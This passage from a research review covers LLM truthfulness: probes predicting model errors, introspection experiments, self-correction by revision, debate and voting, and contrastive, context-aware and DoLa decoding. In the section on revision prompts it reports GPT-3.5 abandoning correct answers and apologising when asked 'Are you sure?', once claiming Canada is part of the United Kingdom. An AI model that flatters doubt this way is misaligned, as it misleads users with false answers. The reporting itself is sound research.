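Ashuach and colleagues designed a more thorough test. They recorded whether three open models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, answered each question correctly. They then fitted probes to predict, for example, Llama's correctness from Llama's activations at the end of the question, before it answered. Other probes predicted Llama's correctness from Qwen's or Gemma's activations on the same question, or from those of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for comparison. If the probe on Llama's own activations predicts better, those activations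 contain information about Llama's errors that the others lack. Three datasets tested factual recall and two tested mathematics.

On the full test sets, a model's own internal states generally predicted its errors no better than another model's states did. In mathematics, probes trained on other models' states did as well as probes trained on the model's own. On factual questions, only Gemma's own states had a small lead. Gemma's states were also the best at predicting the other models' errors, so the lead may just reflect richer representations of the questions. A customer who can't see inside a closed model might therefore still predict many of its errors by running an open model on the same questions, provided someone has marked enough of the closed model's answers to train the probe.

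However, the comparison could miss private knowledge in both models, because they usually succeed and fail together. Both were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A signal that Gemma is about to fail will therefore often predict Llama's failure too. So Ashuach and colleagues also scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a rival probe could then have succeeded just by learning to predict the opposite of its own model's result.

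On these questions, a model's own probe beat the best rival in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, with a statistically significant advantage each time. There was still no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable from roughly the tenth to fifteenth layer, and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it comes from fact retrieval, which differs between models, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends on its structure and is detectable from any model.

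The researchers put the factual advantage at about 5%, meaning that a model's own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the best rival's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. The difference in AUROC was between about 0.015 and 0.034 when they added a larger Qwen model to the rivals. Those figures imply that, for Gemma on the trivia questions, the best rival scored about 0.50, which is chance, and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. On the full set of trivia questions, both were near 0.74. Most of what made errors predictable was therefore available to the rivals, and where they failed, the model's own states were not much better, at least on average across layers. At the best single layer, the difference in this case rose to 0.08.

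In a further check, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained probes on the model's activations for those words alone. For factual questions, these probes recovered 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. Much of the signal therefore seems to be the model's familiarity with the things a question mentions.

One objection is that the questions on which models disagree are harder or unusual, and that a model's own probe copes better with unusual material. Ashuach and colleagues reply that such questions should have lowered all probes' scores equally, but the rival probes' scores fell further. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, and they describe their evidence as correlational. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, had a significant advantage on two of the three factual datasets. They did not test a frontier model.

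### Experiments on other inner states

The better-known experiments on introspection test whether a model can predict its own behaviour or report what is happening in its activations, not whether it can tell that a factual answer is wrong.

Some studies test whether a model can predict its own behaviour. Binder and colleagues (2025), as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, fine-tuned a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Ashuach and colleagues add that the advantage was often limited to simple settings. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduced Introspect-Bench, which requires no fine-tuning. In one task, a model must predict, without intermediate reasoning, which word will appear at a given position among the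 first ten words of its reply. In others, it predicts its choice in an ethical dilemma or identifies which of five similar prompts led to one of its replies. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021), but no model led on every task.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether Claude models can detect changes made directly to their activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a word such as "dust", subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the model's activations while it answered a new prompt. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then identified the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus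 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreeing does not explain the result.

Critics mainly object that a model can often produce such reports from information that anyone could see. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments about sentences, such as whether they are grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. Song and colleagues also re-examined a claim that models can report their sampling temperature. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues,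 2026) reports their finding that a model that had just written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and that a different model could guess as well from the same text. Aoki and colleagues then tested whether models can control an inner state that the text does not reveal. They had four models each repeat a fixed sentence while trying to raise a score computed from the model's activations. The effects were small and inconsistent.

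Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a control to Lindsey's experiment. In some trials they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could choose only between "injection" and "nothing", but they also reported injections in many of the trials that had only the unusual prompt. They still couldn't distinguish injections from unusual prompts when given a third option for prompt tampering. Their reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to something unusual. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on Claude Opus 4.1, so their result weakens the inference from Lindsey's design but doesn't show that Claude fails.

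They also re-examined an experiment closer to factual knowledge. Models had to predict whether their own knowledge (that the capital of France is Paris) or a contradictory claim in the prompt (that it is Rome) had more influence on their internal processing. A classifier that received only basic representations of two of the names, and never saw the prompt, did at least as well as the models. On questions about the influence of Gemma 3 27B's own knowledge, the classifier was right 57% of the time and the model 48%.

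Singh and colleagues go further and argue that even private access to inner states would not be enough for introspection. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever their overall size passed a threshold. The report would be accurate and would depend on inner states, but few would call it introspection. Singh and colleagues would require evidence that the model represents its own states as such. This requirement matters for claims about machine self-awareness but much less for catching false answers, where a crude threshold would be useful if it worked.

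None of these experiments involved a learned misconception, which is the more important limit for truthfulness. An injected concept disturbs the model's normal processing, and some models can sometimes report the disturbance. A misconception learned in training is part of that normal processing, so a model that detects only what is unusual would not report it.

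## Asking the model to review and revise its own answer

A signal of doubt marks an answer as suspect but doesn't correct it. The simplest way to correct it is to send the draft back to the same model and ask for a review and a new answer. This is called intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information, such as search results, program output or human feedback. Its users hope that the model can recognise an error more easily than avoid one.

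### Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification

In Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, a single model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and then uses the feedback to rewrite it. The last two steps can repeat. In one task, which was to write a text containing 20 to 30 given words, they reported that revision raised the share of words included from 44% to 67%.

Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced the same year, replaces the open-ended feedback with specific questions. Suppose a user asks for politicians born in New York.

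1. The model drafts a list.
2. It writes a check question for each name, such as "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?"
3. It answers each question without seeing the draft.
4. It rewrites the list, leaving out the names that the answers contradict.

The third step keeps the draft out of the prompt because any text in the prompt influences the tokens that follow. If the draft lists Bloomberg as a native New Yorker, a model with the draft in its prompt will tend to repeat the claim. The separate question is also easier than the original because the model only has to recall one birthplace. It may well answer "Boston", which is correct, even though it put Bloomberg on the list. The method therefore suits facts that a model has learned but failed to use. If the model learned the wrong birthplace, the check will probably confirm the error.

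### Revision without the right answers

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested revision on three benchmarks where earlier papers had reported large gains. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts, which the model had to answer without documents to consult. The model answered each question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

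In the earlier papers, revision stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the known correct answer, so the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this check. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, stopping once right | Revised twice without that help |
|---|---|---|---|
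| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The gains in the middle column required very little skill at revision. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that crossed out each rejected option and picked another at random would find the right one within two retries half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it actually reached.

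Without access to the correct answers, the model has to determine whether to keep its first answer. GPT-3.5 kept it on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than fixed a wrong one. On one problem, it had correctly calculated that a man spends $75 on yogurt, but when prompted to find problems with the answer, it responded that it had made a mistake. Huang and colleagues conclude that models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct.

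Some of the losses are more convincing than others. To save money, the researchers tested the models other than GPT-3.5 on only 200 questions per benchmark (100 for HotpotQA). GPT-4-Turbo's fall from 84% to 83% on CommonSenseQA is therefore a difference of two questions. Llama 2's fall from 62% to 36.5% on GSM8K is far too large to be noise. GPT-3.5's steep fall on CommonSenseQA is also far too large, although a prompt that tells the model to find problems may have caused much of it.

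### Comparisons that favoured revision

Huang and colleagues also re-examined Self-Refine's word-inclusion task. The original first prompt did not clearly include the requirement to use all the words, whereas the feedback step had the model identify the missing ones. In their rerun with GPT-3.5, the original procedure raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1% and took seven calls to the model. When they revised the first prompt to instruct the model to include all the words, a single call reached 81.8% coverage, and the Self-Refine procedure lowered that to 75.1%.

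*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found similar problems across the literature. Some studies used information that no real user would have, such as the correct answer. Reflexion, for example, told the model whether its answer matched the reference. Other studies started from needlessly poor drafts. Some asked a model to remove harmful content from a reply but hadn't asked for a harmless reply in the first place. In Self-Refine, some of the example prompts for the first draft contained wrong labels. Kamoi and colleagues argue that a fair test must start from the best first answer the same model can produce with the same information.

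Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, report steady gains on tasks such as avoiding social bias, compared with a model that received no instruction to avoid it. But the first "round" only added that instruction to the question, and later rounds brought no further improvement on the bias task, so the gain there came from a better first prompt. Later rounds did help with removing toxic language.

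Kamoi and colleagues reviewed papers up to May 2024 and found no major study in which, under fair conditions, a model improved its answers to general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to generate. They make an exception for tasks where checking is clearly easier than answering. In Chain-of-Verification, for example, the model can check a list one item at a time, and in the word-inclusion task it only has to look for the words. On other tasks, they attribute the difficulty to producing reliable feedback, which models can usually use once they have it. Tyen and colleagues (2024) similarly found that models could correct an error in a reasoning task if someone pointed it out but could not find it themselves.

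A model can describe an error well after being told the answer, even if it could not catch the error beforehand. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the writers' ages, then gave them the correct ages and asked them to explain their guesses. One model identified its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, though it had been the least accurate and most confident model before the reveal. The test used only three texts and did not ask the models to revise their answers.

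### How the wording of the request matters

"Are you sure?" is probably the most common request for revision. In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) asked GPT-3.5 this after each answer to the multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 45% after one repetition and stayed there. Expected calibration error rose from 0.17 to 0.30 as the model became more overconfident. Every reply began with an apology, even when the previous answer was correct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Canada is not part of the United Kingdom. When asked "Are you sure?", it apologised for the confusion and changed its answer to say that Canada is part of the United Kingdom.

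Krishna and colleagues suspected that the model took the question as a hint that it was wrong, so they repeated the original question instead. Apologies fell to 44% of replies, and accuracy rose from 69.1% to 74.2% over ten iterations. A version that also asked for relevant facts eliminated the apologies and raised accuracy from 68.7% to 73.7%.

This is the most direct evidence that revision can make a frozen model more truthful, but it comes from one old model. The test's options also include the true answer, often with surface features that give it away, so the model never has to produce a fact it lacks. Repeating the question beat a majority vote over repeated answers, by about 73% to 66%, but the vote also scored below a single first answer, which suggests it was a weak baseline.

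Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied directly to Huang and colleagues. They argued that a prompt such as "find problems with your answer" makes a model more likely to change its answer, and that random sampling causes more needless changes. Asked where one can find a snake in tall grass, GPT-3.5 first chose "field". After the prompt to find problems, it switched to "tropical forest" on the grounds that snakes also live in other places. When the researchers instead used a neutral prompt, asking the model to verify whether the response gave the most appropriate answer, it kept "field". They also set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked the most probable token.

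With both changes, four models improved by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points on average across six benchmarks. The prompt to find problems had lowered GPT-4's score by almost 9 points and Llama 3.1's by almost 12. Liu and colleagues therefore make a good case that earlier prompts made revision look more harmful than it is, but a weaker case that revision helps. For example, GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA, from 75.92% to 76.00%, amounts to a single question.

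The reported gains are larger for Qwen 2.5, but the initial scores in that test look odd. The 14-billion-parameter model started at 74.5% on GSM8K, well below the 3-billion-parameter model's 85.2%. Revision then raised the larger model's score to 88.6%. The larger model could probably have scored higher from the start, and revision may have corrected a problem with its first answers, such as their format.

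A later experiment also casts doubt on neutral wording as a general remedy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gave 11 open models five requests to revise the same first answers, ranging from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to switch. All five requests lowered average accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The neutral request lowered it least, and encouraging models more strongly to switch spoiled more additional answers than it corrected. Zhang's neutral request differed slightly from the wording Liu and colleagues recommended, because it told the model not to change its answer unless the question contradicted it.

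### The arithmetic of recovery and harm

Whether revision pays depends on how many wrong answers it repairs and how many right ones it spoils. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before revision. Let the recovery rate *r* be the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate *h* the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Out of *N* questions, *N*(1 − *a*) answers start out wrong, and revision repairs *N*(1 − *a*)*r* of them. Another *Na* start out right, and revision spoils *Nah*. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by *N* gives:

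change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

Zhang used this identity to analyse Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ. The model first answered 2,921 of 3,270 questions correctly, or 89.3%. Revision repaired 122 of the 349 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 35.0%, and spoiled 159 of the right ones, a harm rate of 5.4%. So:

change = 0.107 × 0.350 − 0.893 × 0.054 ≈ 0.037 − 0.048 ≈ −0.011

Accuracy fell by about 1.1 points after revision. The model was more than six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong, but it started with more than eight times as many right answers as wrong ones, so it lost more right answers than it gained.

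Revision raises accuracy only if *a* is below the break-even point *r* / (*r* + *h*), where the change is zero. The last column of the table applies this to four of Zhang's examples.

| Model and benchmark | First right | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in points | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 | 92% |
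| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 87% |

The two Llama models had the same recovery rate. The smaller one changed a far larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but still gained 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to lose. The break-even point is only a guide, since the rates will probably change as a model improves. Lee cites a 2026 study by Li, which found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, whose remaining errors are fewer and harder to fix.

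### Results from 29 open models

Zhang evaluated 29 models with up to 123 billion parameters on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from statements about correlation. Some combinations of model and benchmark were missing, leaving 82.

| Benchmark | Combinations tested | Revision lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 |
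| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 |

Revision therefore lowered accuracy in almost half of the combinations. Many of these losses were small, and 12 of the 20 on BoolQ were under one point. Some of the largest changes probably have little to do with the models' judgment. Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, far below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions. Zhang marked answers wrong when the scoring program could not read them, which may explain a result like this.

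The large gain for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K also needs caution, because many of the scores for first answers on that benchmark look implausibly low. Zhang reports 21.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, while Liu and colleagues measured 83.6% for a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. Zhang's models ran with different prompts and output limits, and at least one had only 256 tokens per answer. If a short limit or a strict format ruined many first answers, revision may have "recovered" some answers that the model could have given properly the first time.

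A system can try to revise only the answers that will benefit. Zhang trained a gate, a small classifier that decides from the first answer alone whether to run the revision, using signals such as the model's confidence, the answer's length and whether its format is correct. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% at first, 72.3% when it revised every answer and 86.0% with the gate. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, revising every answer gave 43.0% and the gate gave 43.6%, so nearly all the improvement came from revision itself. The gate can also block useful revisions. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1%.

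Zhang then chose one policy for each combination: keep the first answer, always revise, or use the gate. Accuracy was still lower than that of the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations. Training the gate also requires questions with known answers, so it is a T2 method on the scale in Huang's 2026 review and not strictly training-free.

Zhang reports that paired records of first and revised answers were available to check in only two cases, both on GSM8K. For many of the gate results, Zhang could not confirm that the questions used to fit the gate were separate from those used to test it, so the gains may be overstated. In a separate diagnostic run, Llama-3.1-70B's score on GSM8K fell from about 35.5% to 8.3%, whereas in the main results it rose slightly to 36.1%. The gate results are best read as a reason to run a properly controlled test. The identity is arithmetic and does not depend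 on these records.

### Can a second pass help without new evidence?

There is a simple argument that a model cannot improve its answer by reviewing it. The revised answer depends on the question, the weights, the draft, the request to revise and perhaps some random draws. None of these adds information about the world that the model lacked. If the model already gave the best answer it could, another attempt can only match it or do worse. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that if a model is well trained and the first prompt is good, the first response should already be optimal for that prompt and decoding method, and feedback may only pull the model away from it.

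Reviewing an answer can help because the first pass may not have used everything the model had. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and it may commit to an answer before working through the problem. A second pass adds computation and a different prompt. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 had to work out the cost of gift bags for a party with 16 invited guests, a quarter of whom would not come. It subtracted the absent guests, then applied the 25% reduction again and got $18. On review, it noticed the double reduction and reached the correct answer, $24, using only the facts in the question.

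Liu and colleagues liken revision to chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Their results on CommonSenseQA support the comparison. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% when it answered without reasoning. A review in which it reasoned before reaching a verdict raised the score to 75.92%, the same score it got when it reasoned before its first answer.

The clearest gains come from problems whose answers a model can check using only the question. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included among its tests SAT puzzles, in which one must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%. On average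 it eliminated about two-thirds of the errors, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

The researchers also looked at the 23 parts of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Two language models rated how easy each part was to verify and how much reasoning it needed. Revision tended to help more on parts that were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on parts that needed more reasoning (0.54). Averaged over the models, revision raised scores by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, but lowered them by 2.5 points on questions about sport and 4.3 on film recommendations. The sport questions are closer to the factual questions that matter for truthfulness.

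Even these gains may partly come from better prompts. The first SAT prompt asked for an assignment that satisfies every condition, but only the second told the model to check the conditions one by one. For part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine", while the later prompts asked for reasoning. Stav and colleagues checked that revision brought in no new information about the task, but they did not test whether a more detailed first prompt would have worked as well.

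This could also explain why Gemini 3 Pro, the closest to a frontier reasoning model in these studies, gained so little. Reasoning models often check their work before they answer. On the open-ended part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 80.9% to 82.3%, as revision corrected 1.8% of all answers and made 0.4% wrong. On SAT it rose from 97% to 100%. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a model has less room to improve and may already correct itself while reasoning. Zhang's study included a smaller open reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. On GSM8K, revision corrected 27 of its answers and made 31 wrong, although a length limit cut off many of its reasoning traces. These studies asked already trained models to revise their answers, which is a different method from training a model to correct itself.

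A second pass cannot supply a fact that is in neither the model's weights nor the prompt. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, comes closest to testing this, although it also requires reasoning. When Stav and colleagues had models review their answers to multiple-choice questions from it, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but the model changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 34.2% to 35.4%, and it changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones. These changes look more like new guesses than corrections. A score as low as 11% can also improve by guessing when the question lists the options, as an open question does not. If each question had five options, replacing every one of Haiku's answers with a random alternative would have scored about 22%.

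Models sometimes fail to recall facts they have learned. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovers many of these facts, so a second pass may well recover some too, especially with narrow questions like those in Chain-of-Verification. If the model never learned the fact, a review can at most lead it to withdraw its answer. If it learned a misconception, it will probably judge the answer using the same mistaken belief that produced it.

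### Debate among copies of one model

In Du and colleagues' (2023) version of debate, several copies of one model answer the question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and revises its own, and the exchange can continue for more rounds. The copies have the same weights and see the same question. Random sampling makes their drafts differ but gives them no additional facts about the world.

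Different drafts are still useful, because if a model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, a majority vote will tend to be right. Self-consistency samples several answers and chooses the most common, with no discussion. To measure what discussion adds, debate and voting must be compared using the same number of answers. Huang and colleagues made this comparison on all 1,319 GSM8K problems with three copies of GPT-3.5. Du and colleagues had tested only 100 problems and had compared the whole debate with a vote over three answers.

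| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer scored 76.7%, so debate improved accuracy. But with nine answers, voting scored 5.2 points higher than debate, and the second round of debate did not improve accuracy. Voting may have done better because separate samples tend to make different mistakes, while copies that read each other's answers can adopt the same mistake. These results come from one old model on one mathematics test, and debate might do better where answers are harder to count, as in long texts.

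Ordinary revision also compares poorly with voting. With the neutral prompt of Liu and colleagues, three calls raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.6% to 77.9%. A vote over three answers raised an earlier version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5%. Neither Stav and colleagues nor Zhang compared revision with a vote that used the same amount of compute, so voting might have achieved some of the gains they report with less compute.

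Like other methods that rely on agreement, voting fails when the copies share a misconception. Debate has the same limit, since a copy that answers correctly will face several that disagree. A different model in the debate might supply the correct answer, but that would be external feedback for the first model.

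## Changing word choice and internal activations during generation

Revision and voting start from finished answers, while other methods intervene during generation by changing either the scores used to choose each token or the activations that produce those scores. These methods are based on the premise that a model may represent a fact that it does not state. They cannot supply a fact that is in neither the weights nor the prompt.

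### Evidence that models hold facts they do not state

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) looked for facts that LLaMA-7B, an open model from early 2023, encoded but did not state. They paired each TruthfulQA question with its listed true and false answers and recorded the model's activations as it processed the 5,918 pairs. They then fitted probes to tell the true answers from the false ones. The best probe classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly. Li and colleagues report a gap of 40 percentage points between the probes' accuracy and the model's accuracy when it generated its own answers.

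The gap probably overstates how much the model knew. A probe only has to label an answer true or false, so guessing is right about 50% of the time, whereas a model that writes its own answer has many more ways to be wrong. The probes may also have picked up on surface features such as negation, which Namjoo and colleagues found to reveal many of the true answers in the test's later two-option version.

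The hidden knowledge that Calderon et al. and Gekhman et al. found makes the premise more credible. But a probe shows only that an observer can read a property from the activations, not that the model uses that property to choose its words.

To test that, researchers have to change the activations. Huang describes an experiment in which researchers shifted activations along an estimated "truth" direction, both from true towards false and from false towards true, and measured how far the model's own true-or-false labels changed. Huang considers this more specific evidence than a probe's accuracy, though labelling a statement is still easier than writing a correct one.

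### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding compares two predictions of the next token and favours tokens that are more probable in one than in the other. Huang gives a general formula for the score of a token *w*:

score(*w*) = *a* × log p₊(*w*) − *b* × log p₋(*w*)

Here p₊ is the preferred prediction, p₋ is a reference prediction that the designer expects to be worse, and *a* and *b* are weights. The system either picks the token with the highest score or turns the scores back into probabilities and samples from them. The method promotes whatever the preferred prediction has and the reference lacks, which may or may not be knowledge.

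*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used a large model for the preferred prediction and a much smaller model from the same family for the reference, with both weights equal to 1. In one example, the large model tended to repeat "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" and gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. Small models are even more prone to repetition, so subtracting the small model's prediction put "1961" ahead of both place names.

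The subtraction can also promote nonsense. In the same example, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the small model gave it a probability tens of thousands of times lower, so "NetMessage" had the highest score. The subtraction can also give a good token a low score when both models are confident in it. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score was almost zero, lower than that of some bad continuations.

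Li and colleagues solved both problems with a plausibility limit. The system considers only tokens that have at least a tenth of the probability of the most probable token under the large model:

p₊(*w*) ≥ 0.1 × (highest p₊ of any token)

This excludes "NetMessage" and leaves "orn" as the only candidate, because all other tokens together have a probability of only 0.01, which is less than a tenth of 0.99.

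This work was meant to produce fluent and coherent text. Human raters preferred its output for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from a standard sampling method. Later researchers chose other references, hoping to isolate truth or faithfulness to a source.

### Context-aware decoding

A model may ignore a document in its prompt. In an example from *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023), LLaMA received a passage listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina had won, it still answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date.

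Their remedy, context-aware decoding, has the same model make two predictions at every step, one with the passage in the prompt and one without it. The prediction without the passage is the reference. The weights are *a* = 1 + α and *b* = α, where α sets the strength of the contrast.

Suppose a model learned that Ortiz heads an agency, but a newer document in the prompt names Chen. With α = 1, the weights are *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The exponential of the score is then p₊² ÷ p₋, which is easier to work with.

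| | Chen | Ortiz |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the passage (p₊) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Probability without it (p₋) | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| p₊² ÷ p₋ | 0.16 ÷ 0.02 = 8 | 0.25 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.31 |

Even with the passage in the prompt, ordinary decoding would favour Ortiz. The contrast favours Chen by 8 to 0.31, because the passage raised Chen's probability twentyfold and lowered Ortiz's. If these were the only two candidates, Chen would have 96% of the probability. A weaker contrast (α = 0.5) would give Chen 82%, and ordinary decoding (α = 0) would give 44%.

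The example also shows why a plausibility limit is useful. A stray word whose probability is 0.02 with the passage and 0.00001 without it would score 0.0004 ÷ 0.00001 = 40, higher than both names. The limit would exclude it because 0.02 is less than a tenth of 0.50. Shi and colleagues' formula has no such limit.

Context-aware decoding makes answers more faithful to the passage, which makes them more truthful only if the passage is right. If the passage were wrong and Ortiz still headed the agency, the calculation would be the same, and the method would replace a true answer with a false one.

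One of the main tests that Shi and colleagues used, NQ-Swap, rewards false answers. It replaces the correct name in a question's supporting document with a random one, and the model scores a point for giving the random name. Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's score on this test from 9.6% to 37.7%. On the original questions, where the document is right, the score rose from 23.8% to 34.0%, which is better evidence that truthfulness improved.

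The gains were much smaller for FLAN-T5, which was further trained to follow instructions. The 11-billion-parameter version's score rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on the swapped documents but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the originals. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to FLAN-T5's training on that question set. Current assistants are also trained to follow instructions, so FLAN-T5's results are probably closer to what they would show than LLaMA's are.

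Context-aware decoding also improved summaries. On a set of news articles, it raised LLaMA-30B's score on an automatic measure of factual consistency from 76.8 to 87.8. In one example, a model using ordinary decoding summarised an article about the death of an actor called Lally and added that he was 82 and from "Westminister", neither of which was in the article. With context-aware decoding, it mentioned only his best-known roles and his death in hospital, which the article supported. Faithfulness to the document is the right goal in summarising, because a summary should assert only what the document supports.

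### DoLa

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) takes the reference prediction from the model's own earlier layers. A model normally converts only the last layer's activations into token probabilities. Applying the same conversion to an earlier layer shows roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

Chuang and colleagues compared these early predictions with the final one while LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. For words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, the prediction had settled by the middle layers. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" it was still changing in the last few layers. The researchers suspected that the later layers were adding factual knowledge, and designed DoLa to amplify what those layers contribute. For each token, it works as follows:

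1. Compute a prediction from every second layer within a chosen range.
2. Select the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions.
3. Discard every token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability.
4. Score each remaining token by log p(final layer) − log p(selected layer).

For example, when asked for the capital of Washington state, a model might give Seattle, the better-known city, a probability of 0.40 in both the early and the final layer, while the probability of Olympia, the correct answer, rises from 0.03 to 0.30. Ordinary decoding would favour Seattle. DoLa picks Olympia because its ratio of final to early probability is 10, compared with 1 for Seattle.

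A token's rise across the layers doesn't prove that it is correct, because, as Huang points out, the rise can also come from an instruction taking effect or from the model becoming more confident in a mistake. In tests by Chuang and colleagues, selecting a layer at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding. The best range of layers also varied with the task. Higher layers worked better for TruthfulQA, and lower layers for long paragraphs and reasoning.

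On TruthfulQA's open questions, the four sizes of LLaMA changed as follows. Each cell gives the percentage of answers without and then with DoLa.

| Model | True | Informative | True and informative | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
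| LLaMA-65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

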